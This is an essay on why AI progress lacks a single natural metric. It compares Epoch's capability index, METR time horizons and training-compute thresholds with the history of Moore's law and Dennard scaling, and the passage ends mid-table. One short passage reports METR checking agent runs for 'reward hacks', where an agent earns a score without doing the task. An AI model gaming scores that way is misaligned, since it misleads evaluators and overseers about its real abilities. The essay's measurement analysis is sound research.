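# Why AI Progress Has No Single Natural Metric

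## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Several organisations publish figures for how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is improving. Two widely used ones give curves of different shapes, although they largely cover the same frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest capability available at a given date. Capability is what a system can do when people use it well. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one number. Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, publishes time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. Time horizons have grown exponentially. METR's *Task-Completion Time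 Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fits the models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line does.

OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, scores 126.2 on Epoch's index, and its GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates GPT-4's time horizon at about 4 minutes, while METR puts GPT-5's at around 2 hours and 17 minutes. So a gain of about 24 points on the index corresponds to a time horizon about 34 times as long. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, lies between the two on both measures. It scores 147.1 on the index, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), which introduced the time horizon metric, puts its horizon at around 110 minutes.

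The charts are consistent with each other. When the index launched, Epoch AI observed that a 5-point increase corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If $E$ is a model's index score and $H$ its horizon, then $H \approx H_0 \cdot 2^{(E-E_0)/5}$, so linear growth in $E$ means exponential growth in $H$. This formula gives a 27-fold increase in the horizon from GPT-4 to GPT-5, fairly close to the measured 34-fold increase. In a comparison of several measures, Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the time horizon because that makes its growth roughly linear. The question "How fast is AI improving?" therefore has no answer until someone chooses both a measure and a scale for it, such as linear or logarithmic.

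The index's trend is not perfectly straight. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on the AI company Anthropic's internal version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though the cause remains uncertain.

### Laws of technological progress

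A law of technological progress is a stable relation between one variable and either time or effort. Moore's law relates a variable to time. *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023) gives it as a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years since 1965. The formula is $N(t) = N_0 \cdot 2^{t/T}$, where the doubling time $T$ is constant. Wright's law, which came from aircraft manufacturing in the 1930s, relates a variable to effort. Under it, the cost of a unit falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Both are laws only in a loose sense, since they are regularities that people found in the records and no physics enforces them. They are called laws because they continued to hold after people noticed them.

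Forecasters want such a relation because it lets them predict without a theory of the mechanism. A computer maker in 1985 could plan for the chips of 1995 without knowing how engineers would build them. People hope to use METR's chart in much the same way. AI researchers and Wall Street investors search it for signs that the boom is speeding up or tapering off, according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?*, reprinted from the New York Times, and companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope that the curve continues. People who want AI development to slow down also use the chart. Nguyen and Fithian mention the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders among those whose advocacy it helped.

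A reliable variable would also help in setting limits. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits, defined partly by how well their models predict text, and cross each one only once their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a particular milestone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), welcomed the idea of shared measures but found drawbacks in basing a limit on text prediction. Such a limit is reliable only if a given value of its variable means the same thing next year as it does today.

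### What different scales can support

Moore's law has the advantage that transistors are physical objects, which anyone with the right equipment can count. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, the vertical axis of METR's chart instead shows a statistical estimate, which other statisticians can criticise and improve. It helps to know what kinds of claim a set of numbers can support before asking whether such an estimate can serve the same purpose as a transistor count.

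Race placings form an ordinal scale. They give the order in which the runners finished but not the gaps between them, so second place may be a hundredth of a second behind first or a whole minute. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which differences are also meaningful. Going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30, and this stays true in Fahrenheit, where the three temperatures are 50, 68 and 86. But zero Celsius is only the point at which water freezes, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10 (in Fahrenheit, 68 is not twice 50). The Kelvin scale starts from absolute zero, which makes it a ratio scale. The same two temperatures are about 283 and 293 kelvin, so the warmer one is about 3.5% hotter.

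Common statements about AI progress need different scales:

| Statement | Weakest scale that supports it |
|---|---|
| "Model B is better than model A" | Ordinal |
| "The step from B to C was bigger than the step from A to B" | Interval |
| "Progress is accelerating" | Interval |
| "B is twice as good as A" | Ratio |
| "Capability is growing exponentially" | Ratio |

The claim that AI progress is accelerating requires an interval scale because it compares the sizes of steps over equal periods. Stretching one part of the scale and compressing another can make an acceleration appear or vanish without changing any model's rank.

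Epoch AI describes its index as linear, meaning that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally impressive whether it starts from 100 or from 140. Epoch is therefore claiming only an interval scale, on which differences between scores are meaningful but ratios are not. It set the scale's zero point and units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so it would be meaningless to call GPT-5 19% more capable than GPT-4 because GPT-4 scores 126.

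Time horizons use a stronger scale, because minutes have a true zero and two hours is twice one hour. But that ratio scale applies to minutes, not to capability, which is what people take the chart to measure. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Moving a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

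### Proxies, construct validity and Goodhart's law

Nobody observes capability directly, so every published figure is a proxy, a quantity people measure in place of the one they care about. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what it is supposed to measure. A written driving exam has good construct validity for knowledge of the rules of the road, but less for driving ability. How much validity a proxy needs depends on the claim. A fairly loose connection is enough to rank learners by driving ability with some confidence, since those who know the rules probably drive better on average. It is not enough to conclude that a learner with double the marks drives twice as well.

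The construct validity of time horizons depends on how human time relates to the underlying difficulty of a task, which is why the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found matters. It also depends on which tasks are in the set. METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems, self-contained and clearly specified, with success criteria that a program can check. Most jobs are messier. METR found that AI agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

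A benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) can also become less valid over time, even if its questions stay the same. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people aim at it. Epoch AI acknowledges that its index overestimates models whose developers have optimised them for particular benchmarks. It sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, do this more aggressively, so the real gap between open and proprietary models may be wider than the gap in their scores. Models can also exploit a scoring rule. METR has people check suspicious runs for "reward hacks", in which an agent earns the score without properly doing the task.

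### From training a model to using it

Proxies for AI progress differ partly because people take them at different points in the life of a model. According to Henshall, developers put in computing power, data, and algorithms that make better use of both. The computing power used for training has grown from around 700,000 operations for the Perceptron Mark I, the first artificial neural network, in the 1950s to an estimated $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ for GPT-4.

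Most of this goes into training a very large set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first stage, the developer's computers run the model on huge amounts of text and adjust those numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The pretraining loss is the model's average error on text it has not seen. A second stage, reinforcement learning (RL), rewards the model for good answers or completed tasks. Kaplan explains that models learn in this stage to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants, among other things. Pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage, so two models with the same loss can differ a good deal in what they do for a user.

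How researchers run a finished model also affects what it can do. To measure a time horizon, METR combines the model with a scaffold, a program that gives it tools and manages its interaction with the task. Researchers choose a suitable scaffold on a small set of practice tasks and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model six independent times on every task in a larger set, with a limit on tokens and time. The result therefore applies to the model with that scaffold and those limits.

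The candidates for a law's variable fall into three groups along this path. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, is an input. Effective compute, which multiplies training compute by a factor for better algorithms, is more or less an input too, though researchers can work out that factor only from results. Pretraining loss, benchmark scores and time horizons are test results, as are Elo ratings, which estimate a model's strength from its wins and losses against others, and composite indices like Epoch's. Revenue, prices, adoption and the value of the work AI does are effects in the world.

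Success in one group need not carry over to another. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from test scores with OpenAI and Google data on AI performance in work inside those companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from the inference, since Naam converted index scores into horizons rather than using horizons that METR measured. Still, a gap of this size would probably not shock METR, which expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

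### The argument and where people dispute it

The case against a Moore's law for AI can be put as follows:

The first premise is that a law of progress needs a variable with certain properties. Most importantly, its values must mean the same thing decades apart, and an increase in it must bring more of what people want.

Premise 2: Each variable that people have proposed for AI lacks at least one of these properties.

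Premise 3: Combining the proposed variables does not supply what is missing.

Conclusion: None of the measures proposed so far, alone or together, is a single natural metric of AI progress.

The claim is that AI progress has no single natural metric, meaning that nothing about AI itself makes one number, or one spacing of its axis, the right one. Anyone can still calculate a number for each model and plot it against time, and somebody could build a better measure in future.

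Each premise has serious opponents. Those who reject the need for special properties can argue that a forecaster only needs a relation that keeps holding, and METR's has held for years. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told the New York Times that the group had not expected "such a clear trend and such a straight line" (straight on a logarithmic axis). But the relation has been less stable than a law should be. The Times also reported that the doubling time has fallen from about seven months to three or four, and METR (2026) has acknowledged that the trend is somewhat sensitive to which tasks are in the set. A forecaster who relied on the seven-month figure would have been badly wrong within a couple of years, and could not have told whether the models or the measure had changed.

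The time horizon is also the obvious counterexample to the claim that every candidate falls short. It is measured in familiar units, and even Nguyen and Fithian, who criticize how METR estimates it, do not challenge the exponential growth. Its weakness at present is its limited range, since METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

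Epoch AI holds that changes in the slope of its index, which combines many benchmarks, indicate faster or slower progress. As suggestive evidence, the acceleration it found in 2024 roughly coincides with one in METR's time horizons, which sped up by 40% in October of that year. Two measures that bend at about the same time may well reflect the same underlying change. But both rely on overlapping kinds of tests, so a shift in what testers chose to test could also bend both. Nguyen and Fithian point out that Epoch can merge so many benchmarks because it does not tie its scale to an outside quantity such as human time, which makes the index harder to interpret. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on whether the pattern of scores across many benchmarks is enough to give the index's points a fixed meaning without an outside unit.

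## Why transistor count worked as the variable of Moore's law

Moore's law began as a claim about manufacturing cost. An integrated circuit puts many components, such as transistors, resistors and diodes, on one silicon chip. Gordon Moore (2006) recalled in *Moore's Law at 40* that in the mid-1960s such a circuit still cost much more than the same circuit wired together from separate parts. When *Electronics* magazine asked Moore, who directed research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, to forecast the industry's next ten years, he wanted to persuade its readers that integrated circuits would become the cheaper option. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) therefore worked out how many components a manufacturer should put on a chip and how fast that number was changing.

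### What Moore plotted

A chip with more components spreads the cost of silicon and packaging over more of them. But any component may be faulty, and one fault can ruin the whole chip, so manufacturers get fewer working copies of larger chips. A simple model shows how these two effects combine. Suppose that a chip costs a fixed amount $F$ to make and package, and that each component works with probability $y$, independently of the others. A chip with $n$ components then works with probability $y^n$, and the cost per component on working chips is

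$$c(n) = \frac{F}{n\,y^n}$$

The cost per component is lowest at $n = -1/\ln y$, which is close to $1/(1-y)$. If one component in 50 fails, the cheapest design has about 50 components, and if one in 1,000 fails, it has about 1,000. Real factories are more complicated, but the model includes the effect that mattered to Moore. Better manufacturing lowers the cost per component and moves the minimum towards chips with more components.

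The variable in Moore's 1965 graph was the number of components per chip at which each component cost the least to make. He put that number at 50 in 1965 and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing a tenth as much. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew his line through five points, which showed a doubling every year. He extended the line by a decade, from about $2^6$ components (64) to $2^{16}$ (65,536), and predicted chips with 65,000 components by 1975.

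The industry stayed close to that line. In his speech *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore split the roughly 65,000-fold growth since 1959 into its causes. Larger chips accounted for a factor of 20 (4.3 doublings), finer lines for a factor of 32 (5 doublings), and what he called "cleverness" for the remaining factor of about 100 (6.6 doublings). Cleverness was mostly designers finding ways to waste less of the chip's surface.

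Moore thought that designers had nearly run out of space to save, and that cleverness could contribute at most another factor of four. Without cleverness, the other two causes would have produced 9.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 21 months. He later explained that he had rounded the share of cleverness to half, which changes the doubling time from one year to two. He expected the pace to slow only by the end of the decade, because he knew that Intel was developing a very dense kind of memory chip. That product failed because stray radiation wiped its contents, and the pace slowed at once, so his forecast was too high even though the new slope was right.

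The doubling time between two chips is $T = (t_2 - t_1)/\log_2(N_2/N_1)$, where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are their component counts. *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* gives 2,300 transistors for the first logic chip, Intel's 4004 of 1971, and 42 million for the Pentium 4 of November 2000. In *The Node Is Nonsense* (2020), the journalist Samuel K. Moore puts the growth since the 4004 at about 15-million-fold.

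| Chips compared | Growth | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairchild's 1959 transistor and its 60-component circuit of 1965 | 60-fold | 5.9 | 12 months |
| Intel 4004 (1971) and Pentium 4 (2000) | 18,000-fold | 14.2 | 25 months |
| Intel 4004 (1971) and the largest chips of 2020 | 15-million-fold | 23.8 | 25 months |

The doubling time hardly changed in the half century after 1971, but the slowdown in the 1970s mattered a great deal for forecasts. If the count had kept doubling every year from 65,000 in 1975, a chip in 2000 would have had about 2 trillion transistors, or 50,000 times as many as the Pentium 4.

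### Why one number was enough

Buyers care about speed, price, heat and battery life, and few care about transistor count itself. For about thirty years, shrinking transistors improved all four together. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) explained why in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*. The transistors they studied are switches in which a voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls a current between two others. They proposed dividing every dimension of the transistor and its voltages by some factor $\kappa$, and multiplying the concentration of impurities in the silicon by $\kappa$. The electric field inside the transistor then stays the same, and the smaller device behaves like the larger one.

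The current also falls by a factor of $\kappa$, so the power, which is voltage times current, falls by a factor of $\kappa^2$. The circuit has less charge to move, so it switches $\kappa$ times as fast. The table shows the results, including those for $\kappa = 1.4$, which doubles the number of transistors in a given area.

| Quantity | Changes by a factor of | With $\kappa = 1.4$ |
|---|---|---|
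| Transistors per unit of area | $\kappa^2$ | 2 |
| Time to switch | $1/\kappa$ | 0.7 |
| Power per circuit | $1/\kappa^2$ | 0.5 |
| Energy per switching operation | $1/\kappa^3$ | 0.36 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1 |

Dennard and colleagues built two kinds of transistor, one with an insulating layer a fifth as thick as the other's, and found that their electrical behaviour matched closely once the voltages and currents were divided by five.

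The property in the last row of the table made the growth in transistor numbers sustainable. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore’s law* (2026) points out that a chip would eventually melt if it kept gaining transistors and each still produced the same heat. Under Dennard scaling, a chip with twice as many transistors in the same area ran no hotter.

Cost followed density for a different reason. Silicon "real estate", as Moore called it in 2006, had sold for roughly a billion dollars an acre throughout his career. At a constant price per acre, doubling the density halves the price of a transistor. A buyer who knew only that next year's chip was twice as dense could therefore infer much about its speed, power use and price.

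### From trend to target

According to Moore, nobody in the industry explicitly analysed the pace at first. Firms gradually noticed the pattern and tried to continue it. A shared plan, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, then set a formal goal of a new generation of manufacturing technology every three years. Each generation made features about 30% smaller, which doubled the number of transistors in a given area, since $0.7 \times 0.7 \approx 0.5$. The common goal was useful to chip makers and their suppliers because a chip maker cannot print finer lines until a supplier has built the machine that prints them.

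The roadmap also sped up the trend it described, the shrinking of components. Firms that knew their rivals planned a new generation every three years tried to get ahead by introducing one every two. Moore considered this a strong example of how awareness of such trends had driven the industry.

Competition hurt firms that fell behind. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006), a history of the law, describes the race around 1980 to sell the 64K generation of memory chips. American firms tried to use techniques that would also prepare them for the following generation, and ran into delays. Japanese firms upgraded their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. Earlier, when American firms had the market nearly to themselves, such delays would probably have just postponed the whole generation.

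At least the transistor count itself remained a useful measure despite being such a public target, contrary to what Goodhart's law would suggest. To put more transistors on a chip, a firm had to make them smaller, pack them more tightly, or make larger chips with few enough defects to sell. People wanted these improvements anyway.

### Six tests for a rival variable

Each property that made transistor count useful is a test for any variable proposed for a law of AI progress.

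The first test requires the variable to be a count, or a similar quantity on a ratio scale, so that a doubling time is meaningful.

Transistor count passes the second test because it means the same thing across makers and decades. A transistor in a 1971 Intel chip and one in a rival's 2020 chip are both electrically controlled switches, though they differ enormously in size.

Transistor count passes Test 3 because outsiders can check it cheaply. A competitor can buy a chip, photograph its layers and estimate the number of transistors without the maker's help.

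Transistor count passes the fourth test because it has no ceiling in the range of interest. It grew 15-million-fold without reaching a maximum, while a percentage score that starts at 1% can grow only a hundredfold.

Test 5: It is tightly linked to what users value. Dennard scaling provided this link, together with the steady price of silicon.

Test 6: It is hard to raise without real improvement.

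The first four tests are enough for someone who only wants to extend a curve. This is roughly the position of those who say a forecaster needs only a relation that keeps holding. Tests 5 and 6 determine whether the forecast is about anything people care about. Test 6 is especially important to a regulator who sets a limit on the number, because firms will then have a reason to keep it low without changing what their systems can do.

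### How natural the count really was

Mollick argues that Moore's law was a series of different laws, each replacing the last as the industry changed. In 1965 Moore tracked the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component, and in 1975 he tracked the most complex chips on sale. By the early 1980s people applied the law to the density of memory chips, and later also to the speed of processors. In the popular version, performance doubles every 18 months, but no author Mollick spoke to could trace that figure to its source. Intel's *Press Kit* now describes the number of transistors doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost", which restores part of Moore's 1965 economic claim.

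Moore also chose his data points. His 1975 graph has none between 1965 and 1968, because he could find few products from those years that came near the limit of what factories could make. Mollick concludes that including chips from those years would make the graph look much less regular. This criticism is fairer of the graph's smoothness than of the trend. Mollick plotted 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that their density doubled about every 26 months, a curve that accounted for 76% of the variation.

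Counting transistors is also harder when chips differ in what they contain. Blocks of on-chip memory pack transistors much more tightly than blocks of logic, so a factory's measured density depends on the block chosen. Samuel Moore describes several attempts to deal with this. An Intel engineer proposed a weighted average of two common logic circuits, with memory reported separately. Arm, which designs processors, abandoned the search for a single metric and now measures the density of blocks taken from complete designs. Makers of AI benchmarks have similar disputes about what to count and how to weight it.

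The names of chip generations became a less reliable measure than transistor count. Until the mid-1990s, a generation's "node" number was both the length of the gate and half the distance between neighbouring wires. Then the two lengths diverged, and the names stopped matching either. Samuel Moore reports that transistors of the 130-nanometre node had 70-nanometre gates, while Intel's 22-nanometre node of 2011 had 26-nanometre gates and wires whose half-distance was 40 nanometres. Frazzoli (2020), in *Semiconductor industry now “barely in the 18 nm generation” according to IEEE*, reports that the "5-nanometre" generation corresponds to 18 nanometres under the correct definition.

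A node name today fails Test 2 and Test 6 because it doesn't refer to a particular length and a firm can choose a smaller one for its next process. Engineers have proposed replacements. One gives the distance between gates, the distance between wires and the number of layers of transistors. Another gives the densities of logic, memory and the connections between them. Neither combines its components into a single score. Michael Mayberry, then Intel's chief technology officer, told Samuel Moore that "there is no single number that can ever capture how good a node is."

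The most serious failure was in Test 5. Dennard and colleagues had noted in 1974 that one part of a transistor's behaviour does not scale. A small current still flows when the transistor is off, and it depends exponentially on the gate voltage, at a rate that shrinking the transistor does not change. Lowering the voltage at which a transistor turns on therefore lets more current leak. Eventually engineers could not lower voltages in step with dimensions, and denser chips began to run hotter.

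*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) dates the end of Dennard scaling to around 2004. Clock speeds, the rates at which processors step through their instructions, stalled soon afterwards. Manufacturers used their extra transistors to put several processing cores on each chip, which helps with many tasks at once but does little for a single task that can't be split up. Coyle and Hampton compared two kinds of score from the same family of industry benchmarks and found that improvement in the time to finish one task slowed after about 2005, while improvement in the number of tasks completed in a given time continued at its old rate until about 2015. Buyers could no longer tell from the transistor count which kind of improvement to expect.

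### Measuring what computers do

Even while Dennard scaling held, people who wanted to know how good computers were had to measure performance directly, because it could improve without any change in transistor count. Mollick notes that Intel's original 486 processor, from 1989, carried out 20 million instructions per second, while a 1991 version with the same number of transistors carried out 41 million.

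The economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, built the longest series of this kind, starting with clerks who worked by hand. He wanted to measure how many times per second a device could perform a standard bundle of computations. In his units, a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two such numbers in 80 seconds has a computing power of one. No single test works for both a clerk and a modern computer, so he linked several. He used addition speed for early machines, then formulas that also included memory and word length, and finally benchmark suites of demanding programs.

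From 1850 to 2006, computing power by this measure grew about 2 trillion-fold. Computing power per dollar, after inflation, grew about 7 trillion-fold, and the computing power that an hour's wages could buy grew 73 trillion-fold, because wages rose much faster than prices. All three are reasonable measures of how much computing improved, and the largest is 36 times the smallest. Over 156 years, however, their annual growth rates differ by only about 2 percentage points.

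The choice of benchmark made a larger difference over shorter periods. Nordhaus compared two suites for personal computers, SYSmark98 and WorldBench, on the same 30 machines. The suites ranked the machines almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96 between the logarithms of their scores. But performance per dollar improved by 38% a year on SYSmark98 and by 24% on WorldBench. Two tests can therefore give nearly the same ranking and still show different rates of progress. This example is limited evidence, since it covers only 11 months and the standard errors are about 20 percentage points.

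A comparison from 1992 to 2002 has much smaller errors, though the machines differed. WorldBench performance per dollar rose by 52% a year, compared with 62% for computations per second in Nordhaus's series. These are logarithmic rates, so over ten years they compound to about 180-fold and 490-fold.

Government statistics showed slower progress still. The official price index for personal computers fell by about 29% a year relative to other prices between 1990 and 2004, while Nordhaus found that the price of computing power fell by about 58% a year between 1990 and 2002. Over a decade, prices would fall by a factor of 17 at the first rate and by a factor of more than 300 at the second. Part of the gap arises because official statisticians adjusted for the components in a computer and not for the tasks it could perform. Another part arises because people buy computers for more than computation.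 In late 2005, an $809 Dell computer contained a $218 Intel processor, and its drives, ports, software and assembly were probably not getting cheaper nearly as fast. Quality-adjusted prices for AI also depend on whether one prices the product or what it does.

The relation between performance and transistor count was not constant either. Nordhaus found that from 1982 to 2001 computing power grew 18% a year faster than Moore's law, which he took as a doubling every 18 months. Coyle and Hampton studied processors from 1998 onwards and found that performance grew more slowly than transistor count in every period. Performance on their benchmarks improved about a hundredfold after 2000, while a doubling every two years from 2000 to 2022 would give about 2,000-fold. The different benchmarks and machines may explain some of this reversal, but the end of Dennard scaling should also have slowed performance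 growth relative to transistor count.

Nordhaus also gave evidence that linking many tests together need not cause large errors. A colleague timed a modern computer on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. By this direct test, the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person working by hand, compared with 410 billion by the linked series. The two figures differed by only about 15%, even though the series joined different measures across more than a century. This check was possible because a clerk and a modern computer can both add and multiply, but for most of what computers do today, there is no clerk's result to compare with.

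### What remains of the contrast with AI

No single number ever settled every question in computing. Performance benchmarks used arbitrary weights, and their makers revised them every few years. These problems are not unique to measuring AI.

But whatever benchmark people preferred, transistors could be physically counted, and for about thirty years engineers could use Dennard's rules to predict how much faster and more efficient a given increase in density would make a circuit. Nobody has a comparable rule for AI that predicts from a count what a model can do for its users. Training compute can also be counted, and for frontier models it has grown much faster than transistor numbers, but how much capability a given amount produces depends on the algorithms.

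Measures of AI's output also disagree by more than the computer benchmarks did. The 52% and 62% growth rates for computers correspond to doubling times of about 16 and 13 months. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) found that AI papers and patents doubled about every ten years over the long run, while an index they built from thousands of machine learning benchmarks doubled every two and a half to three years. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since papers and patents measure the volume of research, not what the systems can do. But Douglas and Verstyuk note that benchmark scores in language modelling and image classification have an upper bound, and that a chess rating only measures strength relative to other players. They have to add new tests to keep their index growing.

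The history of chips also suggests that we shouldn't reject a metric for AI just because its link to usefulness may break one day. Transistor count passed Test 5 for about thirty years before it largely stopped passing. During that time, engineers had an explanation of why the link held, so when voltages stopped falling they could tell that it was breaking, even though the count was still rising on schedule.

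## Training compute

Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) distinguishes the total for a whole training run from a computer's processing speed, the number of operations it can perform per second. Training compute resembles the transistor count more than any other variable proposed for a law of AI progress does, and legislators have already written it into legislation.

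### Estimating the number of operations

The usual estimate needs two facts about a model, its number of parameters $N$ (the adjustable numbers) and the number of tokens $D$ in its training text:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

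$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for them $N$ includes only the parameters in use.

People who don't know $N$ and $D$ can estimate training compute from the hardware instead. They multiply the number of chips by the training time, the top speed of each chip, and utilisation, which is the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. Heim and Koessler use the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ in a week. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a realistic utilisation might be 40%. At that rate, training the model with 70 billion parameters would take twelve weeks on about 7,000 A100s.

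The hardware method is often the only one available for frontier models. *My picture of the present in AI*, a page on the forum LessWrong, uses it to estimate the training compute of Anthropic's Mythos. The estimate starts from a guess that the company could devote 300 megawatts to training, enough power for about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Three months at 40% utilisation then gives $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ operations. An error in the power, the time or the utilisation produces a proportional error in the result.

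The calculation also assumes that the chips worked with 8-bit numbers. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on the more precise 16-bit numbers, so the same chips would have performed about half as many operations in the same three months at 16 bits. A FLOP is therefore a slightly less uniform unit than a transistor, though a factor of two matters little because training compute grows so fast.

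### The closest match to transistor count

Training compute has a true zero and no ceiling, so its growth can be described by a doubling time. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 per year since 2020 (90% confidence interval of 4 to 6), or a doubling every 5.2 months. By comparison, the number of transistors on a chip took about 25 months to double.

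The growth figure is consistent with Epoch AI's data on spending. Training costs have grown 3.5 times a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 1.49 times as much performance each year since 2023, which together imply that compute grows about 5.2 times a year. Longer training also contributes. Epoch AI found that training runs for frontier language models have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year. It expects further lengthening to stop being worthwhile at around nine months, a limit that developers may reach by about 2027.

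But the trend follows the five models trained with the most compute, which may not be the five most capable. If a developer trains an excellent model with too little compute to make the top five, the trend excludes it and continues upwards.

### Why legislators chose it

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The model's provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a reporting threshold of $10^{26}$ operations. That order is no longer in force, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use the same threshold, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).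 With 15 trillion training tokens, a model reaches the European threshold at about 111 billion parameters and the American one at about 1.1 trillion.

Heim and Koessler, who defend training compute thresholds, argue that compute tracks risk because models trained with more of it predict text better and tend to be more capable. It is also easy to calculate. A developer can estimate it before training starts, but can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists. The company that owns the chips can confirm the figure without learning how the model works. Since compute costs money, a high threshold spares small developers.

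Heim and Koessler also consider the compute threshold hard to evade. A developer that cuts its compute without improving its methods will generally get a weaker model, which is less of a concern to the regulator. Better methods do lower the compute needed for a given capability, but Heim and Koessler regard this as gradual progress rather than evasion. They recommend using compute only as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination, and basing developers' obligations mostly on tests of the models themselves.

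### Equal operations do not buy equal capability

Training compute measures the operations a developer puts into training a model, including wasted ones. Training on badly chosen text takes as many operations per token as training on well-chosen text. Few developers would inflate the count on purpose, because waste is expensive, but a higher count still does not show that a model is better.

Even when operations are used efficiently, the same number can add very different amounts of capability at different stages of training. Researchers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which had additional RL training to improve its reasoning. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems of a mathematics benchmark. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute of GPT-4o's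 pretraining. The researchers think performance would hardly have changed if OpenAI had used that compute for more pretraining instead. They acknowledge that o1 may not have been built on GPT-4o. o1 also used more compute for each answer, so RL does not account for all of the improvement.

R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a cleaner case because it allows a comparison of one model at two points in its training. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during a reinforcement learning stage that used a fifth as much compute as pretraining.

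Nobody knows how many pretraining operations one RL operation should count for in a total of training compute, and the number probably isn't constant. RL works well only on a model that pretraining has already made strong, so how much an operation in one stage improves the model depends on how many operations the developer used in the other.

### Disputes over what to count

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute. In 2024 this made little difference, since later stages usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining. The highest figure they knew of was about 14%, excluding one small robotics model. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI later reported that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, a stage that starts at a tenth of pretraining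 compute would catch up in four to seven months. Growth that fast could not last long, but it was enough to make it important which stages are counted.

Developers also use existing models to write training text for new ones. This synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining for Microsoft's phi-4, an unusually high share. The AI Act's recitals include it in the total, while Executive Order 14110 did not, and neither does Epoch AI in its estimates. Suppose that a developer spends $8 \times 10^{24}$ operations on pretraining, $1.5 \times 10^{24}$ on RL and $2 \times 10^{24}$ on synthetic data:

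| Rule | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Heim and Koessler's proposal | Pretraining | $8.0 \times 10^{24}$ |
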